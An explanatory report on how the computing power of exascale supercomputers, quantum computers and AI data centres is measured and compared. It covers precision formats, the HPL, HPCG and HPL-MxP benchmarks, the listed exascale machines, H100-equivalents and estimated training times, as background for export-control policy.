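# Exascale supercomputers and quantum computers: how powerful they are, how they are tracked, and why hardware is easier to regulate than software

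## What computing power is and how it is counted

Governments treat exascale supercomputers and quantum computers as strategic. An exascale supercomputer does at least 10^18 calculations a second on high-precision numbers, and researchers use it to simulate things they cannot easily test, such as the climate, the flow of air over a wing and the inside of a nuclear weapon. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of machines whose owners submit a test result, listed five exascale machines in November. A quantum computer stores information in single atoms, particles of light or tiny superconducting circuits, and it is faster than an ordinary computer only on certain problems. One is breaking widely used encryption, which is much of why defence ministries care about quantum computers. The data centres that companies build for artificial intelligence (AI) are a third category. Recent US government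 documents use "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence".

People describe all of these machines as "powerful", and the word covers several different quantities.

### Operations, rates and totals

The basic unit for ordinary computers is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, such as 3.7 × 0.052. "Floating-point" refers to how a computer stores such numbers, as a string of digits plus an exponent that places the point, much like scientific notation. Many chips multiply and add in a single step, which engineers count as two operations.

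A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the amount of computation in a job is measured in FLOP. A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s for a full day (86,400 seconds) does 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP. A machine a tenth as fast reaches the same total in ten days, so a legal limit on speed and a legal limit on total computation apply to different people. The common abbreviation "FLOPS" is ambiguous because it can mean either quantity. The usual prefixes are tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18).

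A FLOP count measures how many arithmetic operations a computer does, and a better algorithm can get the same answer with fewer. Strassen's algorithm, for instance, multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers) by splitting them into blocks and doing seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. This is useful for solving practical problems, but TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules it out for ranking runs because it would distort the true rate of execution.

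### Precision

Every FLOP/s figure needs to be given with its precision, which is the number of bits (zeros and ones) the machine uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits and is the standard for scientific simulation, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. With fewer bits, the machine rounds more coarsely. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) tabulates a version of FP8 in which the next number after 1 is 1.125 and the largest is 448. AI training tolerates a surprising amount of rounding, but a climate model often does not, because errors can build up as it feeds each step's result into the next, millions of times over.

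Less precise numbers take less work to process. A number with half the bits needs half the memory and half the data traffic, and the circuit that multiplies it is less than half the size, so a designer can fit at least two in the same space. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the rate, but the actual gain depends on how much silicon the designer gives each format. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) lists rates for four generations of Nvidia chips. On the general-purpose circuits, going from FP64 to FP16, which has a quarter of the bits, multiplies the rate by four on the V100 and the H200, by eight on the A100 and by only two on the B200.

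Special circuits break the rule altogether. From 2017, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, records, makers added "tensor cores" to AI chips. These multiply small matrices in one go, which is most of what a neural network needs. The H100, an Nvidia chip of 2022 that has become a common yardstick, does 34 teraFLOP/s at FP64 on its ordinary circuits. On its tensor cores it does this:

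| Format | How it stores π | H100 tensor-core rate (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 3.141592653589793 | 67 |
| FP16 | 3.140625 | about 990 |
| FP8 | 3.25 | about 1,980 |

Going from FP64 to FP16 cuts the number of bits to a quarter and raises the rate of operations nearly fifteenfold. The rate doubles again from FP16 to FP8, as predicted by the rule that halving the bits doubles the rate.

The FP16 and FP8 rates in the table are half of those on NVIDIA's product page. A hardware guide from the University of Tübingen explains that NVIDIA's rates assume "sparsity", meaning that a fixed share of the numbers are zeros and the chip skips them. Most jobs do not meet that condition, and people can easily include the extra factor of two in comparisons by mistake. Epoch AI says the H100 is 59 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers than at FP32, but the rates in its own table give a ratio of about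 30. Dividing the sparse 8-bit rate by the ordinary FP32 rate gives 59.

Chipmakers have recently been cutting FP64 to make room for AI formats. From the B200 to the B300, the rate at 4-bit precision rose from 10 to 15 petaFLOP/s while the FP64 rate fell from 40 to 1.39 teraFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. For the later Rubin chip, NVIDIA lists 17,500 teraFLOP/s at FP8 and 33 at FP64. The ratio of FP8 to FP64 is therefore about 530 to 1, compared with about 30 to 1 on the H100.

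Researchers disagree about whether this weakens the chips for science, because software can imitate high precision on low-precision circuits. The usual technique, the Ozaki scheme, cuts each 64-bit number into short slices, multiplies the slices on the fast circuits and adds up the results. Dongarra and colleagues (several of them Nvidia staff) report preliminary tests in which this raised a B200's speed at solving a large system of equations from 34.5 to 68.4 teraFLOP/s. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) is optimistic about emulation and describes it as Nvidia's official path to FP64-grade matrix arithmetic. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) disagrees. In its measurements, emulation ran large matrix multiplications up to about four times as fast as the native circuits, but ran a small one at about a tenth of the native speed. Much scientific code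 is also not matrix multiplication. The second paper seems closer to right for supercomputing as a whole, since the large speed-ups all come from the one kind of arithmetic that tensor cores were made for. Either way, a new chip's FP64 rate now depends partly on its software.

### Peak and measured performance

The rates above are theoretical peaks. TOP500 calls the peak a "paper computation". It is the number of operations a chip can complete in one tick of its clock, multiplied by ticks per second and by the number of chips or cores. TOP500's example is an old Intel processor that completes 4 operations per tick at 1.5 billion ticks a second, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. The largest machine on the list, China's LineShine, has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second, so its listed peak of 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s works out to 128 operations per core per tick.

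No program reaches the peak, because circuits spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Measured performance is the rate a machine achieves on a stated program. The TOP500 uses a benchmark called High Performance Linpack. The gap between peak and measured performance varies a lot between machines. In the June 2026 table from TOP500 (2026), two American machines, Frontier and Aurora, have peaks within 4 percent of each other, but Frontier's measured rate is a third higher, at 1.353 exaFLOP/s against 1.012.

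Anyone with a specification sheet can calculate a machine's peak rate without access to it, which makes the peak useful to customs officers. A measured rate is a better guide to what the owner can do with the machine, but the owner has to run the test and publish the result, and the rate applies only to the program used in the test.

### The parts of a machine

The processor (CPU) runs the operating system, reads the program and determines which instruction comes next. It runs a few sequences of instructions very quickly and works well on code with many branches and exceptions. It is now unusual for a machine of LineShine's size to do all its arithmetic on processors, as LineShine does with 304 cores on each chip.

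An accelerator is a chip that gives up some of this flexibility to do more calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU), which engineers originally designed to draw images. It runs thousands of simple calculations in parallel, so it is much faster at work that splits into many similar pieces. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), 291 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list had accelerators. The H100 and Rubin chips are accelerators, as are nearly all chips called AI chips.

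Memory holds the numbers that the circuits work on, and the speed of the memory often matters more than the speed of the circuits. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 420 billion FP64 numbers at eight bytes each. Its circuits can do 67 trillion FP64 operations a second, so each number must be used in about 160 operations to keep them busy. Matrix multiplication reuses its numbers heavily enough to do this, but many simulations use each number only a few times. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin chip has faster memory and half the FP64 rate, so it needs only about 14 operations per number. A program that uses each number 50 times is therefore limited by memory on an H100 but by arithmetic on a Rubin. This is why *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* finds that cuts to FP64 hurt programs that were never limited by arithmetic before.

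The interconnect is the wiring and switches that carry data between chips. An H100 can exchange up to 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours over Nvidia's own links, roughly a quarter of the speed of its memory, and 128 billion over a standard computer slot. Without a fast interconnect, ten thousand accelerators could do many small jobs at once, but they could not work efficiently on one large simulation or train one large model. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* therefore compares chips on memory and interconnect speeds as well as arithmetic.

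### Bits and qubits

A bit is anything that can be in one of two states, labeled 0 and 1. In a chip, it is usually a high or a low voltage. A qubit, the quantum counterpart, can also be in a mixture of 0 and 1 at once, which physicists call superposition (Krelina 2025, *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*). Reading the qubit still gives either 0 or 1, and the mixture determines the probability of each.

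FLOP/s has no useful meaning for a quantum computer. Its basic step is a "gate", an operation that changes the state of one or two qubits. A gate does not add or multiply two decimal numbers, and combining gates to do arithmetic would be very slow. Where a quantum computer has an advantage, it comes from needing far fewer steps than any known ordinary method, so the number of steps per second does not measure that advantage. Qubits also make errors, at rates that differ widely between machines. No formula converts exaFLOP/s into a number of qubits, so a law that covers both kinds of machine needs a separate measure for each.

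### Hardware, software and the law

Hardware consists of chips, the machines that hold them, and the buildings that supply power and cooling. Software is everything that one can write down as information, including algorithms (methods for solving a problem), code (a method in a form that a machine can run) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 billion bytes at 16 bits each. A line that carries a billion bits a second can send a copy of that file in about 19 minutes, and the sender keeps the original, unlike a seller who ships a chip.

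The two are less separate in practice, because software changes what a given chip can do. Dongarra and colleagues describe a program that solves a large system of equations roughly at FP16, calculates the remaining error at FP64 and corrects for it, then repeats the correction until the answer is as accurate as a full FP64 solution. On an A100, this raised the effective speed from 16.9 to 74.6 teraFLOP/s without any change to the hardware.

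Governments have several legal tools for regulating these machines. The best known is export control, which requires a licence to send certain things abroad. A listed-item control applies this requirement to anything whose technical properties match an entry on a published list, such as a chip above a stated peak rate. An end-use control applies it to an item because of what the buyer intends to do with it, even if the item is not on any list. An end-user list names companies and institutions that may not receive some or all goods without a licence. Reporting duties require an owner or developer to tell the government about a large machine or computing job, but not necessarily to ask permission. Investment rules let a government examine or forbid investment in sensitive firms, at home or abroad.

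A listed-item control is only as good as its numerical threshold. What must a machine do to count as exascale, and how does it compare with an AI data centre full of low-precision chips? What would "powerful" mean for a quantum computer, and for which problems would it matter? Can outsiders find and count such machines if the owners don't disclose them? What are the legal thresholds, and do they cover the machines that worry the people who set them? Officials and researchers often say that hardware is easier to regulate than software. If they are right, how much control over what people can do with the machines does a government gain by controlling the machines themselves?

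## What makes a supercomputer exascale

By convention, a supercomputer is exascale if it scores at least 10^18 FLOP/s at FP64 on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the TOP500's benchmark. Nothing in the engineering changes at that threshold, and a machine that scores 0.95 exaFLOP/s can run the same simulations as one that scores 1.0 in about 5 percent more time. Supercomputers have reached this speed quickly. In November 2020, all 500 machines on the list had a combined score of 2.43 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2020), only about a tenth more than the fastest machine scores now.

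### How HPL works

HPL measures how long a machine takes to solve one very large system of linear equations. It uses the elimination method that schools teach for two equations. For example, given 2x + y = 5 and 4x + 5y = 13, subtracting twice the first from the second leaves 3y = 3, so y is 1 and x is 2. With n equations in n unknowns, the program writes the coefficients into an n-by-n matrix and eliminates the unknowns one column at a time. The matrix is dense, which means almost none of its entries are zero, so the program can't save much work by skipping zeros.

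On a supercomputer the elimination goes in rounds, which Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026), in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, describe for Aurora:

1. The processors take a narrow strip of columns (384 wide on Aurora) and do the elimination inside it. For each column they look for the largest number to divide by, which keeps rounding errors small.
2. They send the finished strip over the network to the other nodes (a node is one self-contained computer within the machine), and the nodes swap rows to match the choices made in the strip.
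3. The accelerators update the rest of the matrix by subtracting multiples of the rows already dealt with. For a whole strip at once, this is a matrix multiplication.
4. The program repeats all this on the smaller matrix that remains.

Aurora goes through about 75,000 rounds. The program then works backwards from the last equation to find all the unknowns.

The number of operations follows from the size of the matrix. When m rows and columns remain, eliminating one more unknown changes about m² numbers. Each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction, so the step takes about 2m² FLOP. Adding up the steps from m = n down to m = 1 gives about (2/3)n³. The score is this total divided by the running time. Strassen's shortcut is banned because the total would include multiplications the machine never did.

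*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives n as 37,647,359. Two-thirds of n³ is 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP, so at LineShine's score of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the run takes about 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours.

HPL gives a flattering measure of a machine's speed because the work grows as the cube of n while the data grows only as the square. LineShine's matrix holds 1.4 × 10^15 numbers, which at eight bytes each fill 11.3 petabytes of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. The program does an average of 25 million operations for each number, so the arithmetic circuits seldom run short of data. Owners may choose n, so they make it as large as memory allows. The advantage fades towards the end of a run, when little of the matrix is left. On Aurora, Goto and colleagues measured the point at which swapping rows takes longer than multiplying, and the machine's speed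 drops there. A larger n postpones that point.

### The five machines

TOP500 reports that the top ten did not change between its June and November 2026 lists, so both lists include the same five exascale machines.

| Machine | HPL score (exaFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Power (megawatts) | Processor type | Owner or host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 80% | 42.2 | LX2 processors only | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China |
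| El Capitan | 1.809 | 64% | 29.7 | AMD MI300A, a processor and accelerator in one package | US Department of Energy, National Nuclear Security Administration (Lawrence Livermore) |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 66% | 24.6 | AMD processors with MI250X accelerators | US Department of Energy, Office of Science (Oak Ridge) |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 51% | 38.7 | Intel processors with Intel accelerators | US Department of Energy, Office of Science (Argonne) |
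| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 82% | 15.8 | Nvidia GH200, a processor paired with an accelerator | EuroHPC and the Jülich research centre, Germany |

JUPITER joined the other exascale machines in November 2025 with a new measurement of 1.000 exaFLOP/s, exactly the threshold, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). The order at the top depends on ranking machines by measured score. Ranked by theoretical peak, El Capitan would come first at 2.821 exaFLOP/s, ahead of LineShine at 2.736.

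Aurora's 51 percent is low partly because of how people calculate the peak. The peak includes all the FP64 arithmetic that Aurora's ordinary processors could do, but Goto and colleagues explain that during the HPL run those processors are occupied with managing the accelerators and working on the strips.

At least two other Chinese machines might qualify. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of ageing reactor steel that used both, gives FP64 peaks of 1.6 exaFLOP/s for Tianhe-3 and 1.5 for New Sunway. Neither is on the list, because China stopped reporting most of its large machines. New Sunway would need to reach two-thirds of its peak to qualify. LineShine and JUPITER exceed that share of their own peaks, while the three American machines fall slightly or well below it, so the peak alone does not show whether New Sunway is exascale.

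### HPCG and HPL-MxP

Many simulations do very different calculations from HPL. A program that models heat or airflow usually divides space into a grid, and the equation for each grid point involves only that point and its neighbours. The resulting matrix is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero. Gluck, Mimran and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating Sparse Linear Solvers with an Optical Laser Processing Unit* that solving sparse systems often takes up most of the running time and energy in scientific computing. Most of these researchers work for a company that develops special hardware for the problem, but the claim is common in the field.

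The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) measures this kind of work. The program starts from a guess at the solution and improves it repeatedly, multiplying the sparse matrix by a list of numbers each time. The machine fetches each non-zero entry from memory and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition, so memory traffic limits the score, and faster arithmetic circuits would hardly raise it.

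By a rough calculation, memory speed limits LineShine to at most 45 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, less than 2 percent of its peak. Each of its 45,360 processors can read about 4 trillion bytes a second from its fastest memory, or half a trillion FP64 numbers. At two operations per number, that allows 1 teraFLOP/s per processor, compared with a peak of 60.3. LineShine's score in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking is 22.0 petaFLOP/s. Much of the difference is probably because the program must also fetch the position of each non-zero entry and exchange results between nodes.

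The machines rank differently on HPCG than on HPL. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, has only a fifth of LineShine's HPL score but reaches 16.0 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, ahead of Frontier at 14.05. Aurora reaches 5.61, just behind HPC7, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni and has little more than half of Aurora's HPL score. JUPITER has no HPCG result.

The third benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows mixed precision. It solves a dense system mostly at low precision and makes corrections at FP64, much as the A100 did in the previous section. In TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaFLOP/s, followed by Aurora with 11.6, Frontier with 11.4 and LineShine with 7.92. LineShine's score is only 3.6 times its HPL score, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan and 11.5 times for Aurora. The LX2's peak at FP16 is exactly four times its peak at FP64, compared with nearly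 15 times for an H100, so LineShine's factor of 3.6 is close to the most that its hardware allows.

Aurora's 11.5-fold gain comes from moving less data as well as from faster circuits. Its team stored the matrix at 16 bits per number, which left room for twice as many equations and much larger blocks. Larger blocks allow more arithmetic for each number moved.

For someone deciding whether to run a program on LineShine, the four figures mean different things:

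| Figure | LineShine (exaFLOP/s) | Share of FP64 peak | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2.736 | 100% | The ceiling for any FP64 program |
| HPL | 2.198 | 80% | Speed on work that is mostly large matrix multiplication |
| HPCG | 0.022 | 0.8% | Speed on grid simulations that use each number only once or twice |
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 | 290% | Speed when FP16 is good enough for most of the work |

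Real programs can perform near the bottom of this range. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation of a human-scale brain on LineShine, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Dongarra reports that it ran at 24.44 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 nodes, about 1.1 percent of those nodes' FP64 peak. HPCG would have predicted that far better than HPL. The developers report that the program ran nearly as efficiently on many nodes as on few, and a simulation that mostly looks up connections and passes on signals has little arithmetic to do, so the low percentage doesn't mean the program was badly written.

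### Power, data and failures

Power is the first limit an owner meets. On HPL, LineShine does 52 billion operations per joule, JUPITER 63 billion and Aurora 26 billion. LineShine's four-and-a-half-hour run used about 190 megawatt-hours. A machine with the same score but Aurora's efficiency would draw 84 megawatts, about twice LineShine's draw. Small machines are somewhat more efficient. The best on the efficiency ranking, a French system called KAIROS, does 73 billion operations per joule with the same basic design as JUPITER, but its HPL score is only 0.3% of JUPITER's.

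Until the mid-2000s, engineers could make chips faster without raising power much. Under what was called Dennard scaling, a transistor's power use fell in proportion to its area as it shrank, so engineers could run the chip faster without overheating it. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* links the end of Dennard scaling to the slower growth of the TOP500 from 2008. Designers have since relied on doing more at once, with more cores and more operations per clock cycle.

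Moving data to all these circuits takes time and energy. The LX2 has 32 gigabytes of very fast memory in the same package as its cores and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside. Across the machine, the fast memory adds up to about 1.5 petabytes, so most of the 11.3-petabyte HPL matrix has to stay in the slower memory until the program needs it. Each processor has eight clusters of 38 cores, and *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a paper on particle-physics simulations, notes that fast memory is fast only for the cluster it is attached to. The programmers therefore gave each cluster its own part of the problem and kept the data for that part next to that cluster.

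Communication between nodes is slower still. A LineShine node can read 8 trillion bytes a second from its own fast memory but exchange only 0.2 trillion with the network, a fortieth as much. A single hop takes a message 1.07 microseconds, long enough for the node to do about 130 million operations. The network also has less capacity towards the top. Dongarra gives a capacity of at least 3.5 petabits a second between the two halves of the machine, roughly a fifth of what the nodes in one half could send if they all transmitted at full speed. Full capacity everywhere would need many more switches and cables.

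Aurora shows roughly how much total performance is lost when nodes work together. One Aurora node does 139 teraFLOP/s on HPL by itself, so 9,234 nodes would do 1.284 exaFLOP/s if nothing were lost. The measured score is 1.012 exaFLOP/s, or 79 percent of that. Goto and colleagues caution that the 21 percent loss includes the effects of uneven workloads and differences in problem size as well as the network.

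Failures also become routine at this scale. If each processor fails on average once in fifty years, one among 45,360 will fail about every ten hours, and the chance of a failure during a run of four and a half hours is more than one in three. This estimate excludes the machine's millions of other parts. In a program as tightly connected as HPL, a single fault can end the whole job. Long simulations therefore save their state at intervals, which takes time and storage.

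A part can also slow a run without failing. HPL often combines results from a column of processes, and none can continue until the slowest responds, so a brief network fault stalls them all. Before large runs, the Aurora team tests the machine for slow nodes and unstable links. The team also replaced the most sensitive of these group operations with direct messages between pairs of processes. The stalls seemed to do less damage afterwards, but the team had no machine time for a controlled comparison.

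### Processors alone, or processors with accelerators

In most exascale machines, the accelerators do nearly all the arithmetic. A Frontier node has one 64-core processor and four MI250X accelerators. By Dongarra's figures, the processor contributes 2 of the node's 214 teraFLOP/s. The processor has 512 gigabytes of memory, and the accelerators have another 512 between them (*Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions*, 2026). Programmers have to decide which memory to keep data in and when to copy data from one to the other. On Aurora, the HPL program runs several transfers and calculations at once so that the accelerators don't sit idle during copying.

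LineShine has no separate accelerators, but calling it "CPU-only" is a little misleading because every LX2 core contains a matrix unit, which does the same job as the tensor cores on an AI chip. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on plasma simulation, gives the matrix units a theoretical FP64 rate about four times that of the ordinary vector units. Both kinds of unit use the same memory, so programs don't have to copy data between a processor and an accelerator, and code written for ordinary processors is easier to adapt. To get near peak speed, programmers still need to rewrite the most computationally intensive parts of their code as matrix multiplications, or use software that does this for them.

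The design reduces low-precision speed, as the HPL-MxP scores show, and perhaps energy efficiency. LineShine does fewer operations per joule than El Capitan, JUPITER or even Frontier, which dates from 2022. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the design, because an older manufacturing process would also make a chip less efficient, and the developers have not said who makes the LX2 or by what process. Accelerators do not guarantee efficiency, since Aurora has them and uses twice as much energy per operation as LineShine.

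### What the machines are used for

Most of the published work is science and engineering. One LineShine project simulates the whole Earth's atmosphere, ocean, land and ice on a grid with points a kilometre apart. According to Dongarra, it simulates about one year per day, so a century would take more than three months. Other teams have used LineShine to simulate the airflow around a complete aircraft and to screen 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reports that the machine has also calculated the behaviour of 200 million silicon atoms from the laws of quantum mechanics. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and these figures come from the developers.

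El Capitan's main purpose, by contrast, is to help its owner, the National Nuclear Security Administration, look after the American nuclear arsenal. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so its weapons laboratories turned to simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. These simulations follow shock waves through metal, the behaviour of materials at extreme pressure and the movement of neutrons, all within a tiny fraction of a second. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) mentions this "nuclear weapon stewardship" as a use of supercomputers in the United States and Europe.

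States first restricted supercomputer sales because the machines could simulate weapons. A government that can simulate a warhead in detail needs fewer test explosions, which other countries can detect. But a machine that models shock waves in a warhead can also model them around an aircraft, and no one can tell from its HPL score which use its owner intends.

### Is a machine exascale if it reaches 10^18 only at FP8?

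By the HPL convention, a machine is not exascale if it reaches 1 exaFLOP/s only at lower precision. For example, CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, scored 3.3 exaFLOP/s on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP (TOP500, 2025). That is 24.4 times its ordinary HPL score, which must therefore be about 0.135 exaFLOP/s, so TOP500 doesn't count it as exascale.

The gap is much wider at FP8. At Nvidia's listed rates, 58 Rubin chips have a combined peak of just over 10^18 FLOP/s at FP8, but only 1.9 petaFLOP/s at FP64. That is too little to enter the November 2026 TOP500, where the slowest machine scored 2.857 petaFLOP/s. The FP64 requirement is reasonable for ranking scientific machines, because a climate model that needs 64-bit accuracy would run about as fast on those 58 chips as on a small university cluster. But it is a poor guide to AI work, where the low-precision rate matters.

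Emulating FP64 with the Ozaki scheme makes the exascale threshold less clear, because the scheme works best on large matrix multiplications, which make up most of HPL. A machine that relies on the scheme to reach 10^18 FLOP/s qualifies if the definition requires only FP64 accuracy, but not if it requires FP64 circuits.

People also use "exascale" without specifying a numerical precision. Global Times reports that a Chinese official put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. The newspaper notes that this figure uses a different measure from the TOP500 list's FP64. The figure is more than 130 times the combined score of all 500 machines on the November list, 19.57 exaFLOP/s, but the different measures make that ratio meaningless. A law that used "exascale" without specifying a precision would cover a group of 58 AI chips along with El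 Capitan.

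## How exascale supercomputers compare with AI data centres

Lux, the newest supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, runs both simulations and AI work. The laboratory publishes a peak speed for each: 317 petaFLOP/s at FP64 and 20 exaFLOP/s at FP8. Lux is less than a third of an exascale machine by the HPL convention, which uses FP64, but someone who quotes only the FP8 figure could call it twenty exascale machines. Both figures are for the same roughly 4,000 AMD MI355X chips, each of which can do 78 teraFLOP/s at FP64 and 5 petaFLOP/s at FP8.

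Lux scored 220.79 petaFLOP/s on HPL, about 70 percent of its FP64 peak, and entered the November 2026 TOP500 in 14th place. LineShine, which ranks first, has an HPL score ten times as high, but the two machines are nearly equal for AI work at 16 bits. LineShine's FP16 peak is 10.9 exaFLOP/s, four times its FP64 peak. Lux's is about 10 exaFLOP/s if halving the bits doubles the rate on its chips. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux's builders designed it mainly for AI research. Oak Ridge's next flagship for simulation, Discovery, is due in 2028.

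### Counting in H100-equivalents

An AI data centre is a site with many thousands of linked AI chips, built mainly for low-precision calculations. Owners seldom publish the speed of these sites, so most public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which works from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It gives each site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100-equivalent as a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, without the doubling for sparsity.

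Lux has about 10,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. The largest AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million, nearly 150 times as many. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, is second with 1.019 million. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of power capacity for its computing equipment, while the five exascale machines together draw 151 megawatts when they run the HPL benchmark.

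These estimates change quickly. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives a combined 2.12 million H100-equivalents for the two largest sites in November. By the end of the month the total had risen to 2.49 million, almost entirely because Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by a third.

### Two sites against the whole TOP500

At 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second each, 2.49 million H100-equivalents have a combined peak of about 4,940 exaFLOP/s, 250 times the TOP500's combined score of 19.57 exaFLOP/s. But this compares a theoretical peak at 8 bits with a measured rate at 64 bits. The table repeats the comparison with other ways of counting the AI chips.

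| How the AI chips are counted | Combined rate of the two sites (exaFLOP/s) | Multiple of the TOP500 total |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak | 4,940 | 252 |
| FP16 peak, if all were H100s | 2,470 | 126 |
| FP64 tensor-core peak, if all were H100s | 167 | 8.5 |
| Estimated FP64 score on HPL, if all were H100s | 95 | 4.9 |
| FP64 peak, if all were Rubin chips | 9.3 | 0.5 |

The second row uses the H100's FP16 rate of 990 teraFLOP/s and the third uses its FP64 rate of 67 teraFLOP/s, so the advantage shrinks nearly fifteenfold even though the machines are the same.

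The fourth row replaces the peak with an estimate of the chips' HPL score. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the list, is built from H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives its HPL score as 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s and its FP8 peak as 2.9 × 10^19, about 52 times as much. Dividing the two sites' FP8 peak by 52 gives 95 exaFLOP/s. This is the only row that compares the machines on the same basis. The estimate is probably a little high, because a machine a hundred times the size of Eagle would lose more time to communication.

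The last row shows how much the comparison depends on the type of chip, since an H100-equivalent specifies only the 8-bit rate. About 282,000 Rubin chips would match the two sites at FP8, but their peak FP64 rate would be less than half the TOP500 total. B200 chips would fall in between, at roughly twice the TOP500 total. Epoch AI says that in most cases it lacks details of a site's hardware and infers the chips from the owner's purchases and the date. Outsiders therefore can't work out the true FP64 figure for either site.

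Even so, AI companies have probably overtaken the listed machines at FP64 as well. In March 2025 the largest AI machine was the first Colossus, with 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. If its chips had performed as well as Eagle's, it would have scored about 7.6 exaFLOP/s on HPL, more than four times as much as El Capitan, which was then first on the list. Colossus's owner, xAI (now SpaceXAI), never appeared at the top of the list because entry is voluntary. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company has little reason to interrupt a machine's paying work to run the benchmark.

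A TOP500 score comes from a single program running across a whole machine. Epoch AI, by contrast, counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, even if no network connects them. A site's total is therefore an upper limit on the computing power its owner can apply to one job.

### How long a training run would take

The time a machine would need to train an AI model can be estimated by dividing the total FLOP required by the machine's rate. At its HPL-MxP rate of 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, LineShine would take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

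Real training would be slower. HPL-MxP consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, and LineShine reaches 72 percent of its FP16 peak on it. In training, the chips must also exchange results after every step to keep their model weights identical, and they often have to wait for the network. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve 40 percent of peak on average. At that rate, LineShine would need about 3.6 years. The 40 percent figure comes from experience with accelerators, and a machine made of processors might do better or worse. Failures would add to the time. At one every ten hours, as estimated earlier, they would interrupt the run more than 3,000 times.

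At the same 40 percent, Lux would need two years at FP8. The 2025 Colossus would need 73 days at FP16, and Colossus 2 would need about ten days at FP16 or five at FP8, if all of it could work on one model. LineShine scores ten times higher than Lux on the TOP500, the list most people use to rank supercomputers, but it could take nearly twice as long to train this model. A government could therefore learn very little from the TOP500 about who could train it.

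### Growth

AI data centres have only recently overtaken exascale supercomputers in 16-bit computing performance. By that measure, Pilz and colleagues found that Oak Ridge's Frontier was still the world's largest AI supercomputer in June 2023. A Meta machine had passed it a year later, and by March 2025 Colossus had about fourteen times Frontier's performance.

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest one at the time. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from better chips. The FP64 speed of the TOP500's top-ranked machine grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. At these rates, leading AI supercomputers would become nearly 100 times as fast in five years, and the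 top-ranked TOP500 machine a little over 6 times as fast.

The cost of the hardware and the power it needed both nearly doubled each year. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, while Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each. At these prices, matching the largest company machine of early 2025 would require a government to spend more than ten times what it usually spends on a flagship supercomputer.

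Growth has since been faster than the trend. Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest machine would reach about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site reached 760,000 in late May, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The projection uses 16-bit rates and Epoch AI uses 8-bit rates, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main limit. On their trend, the largest machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

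### Ownership

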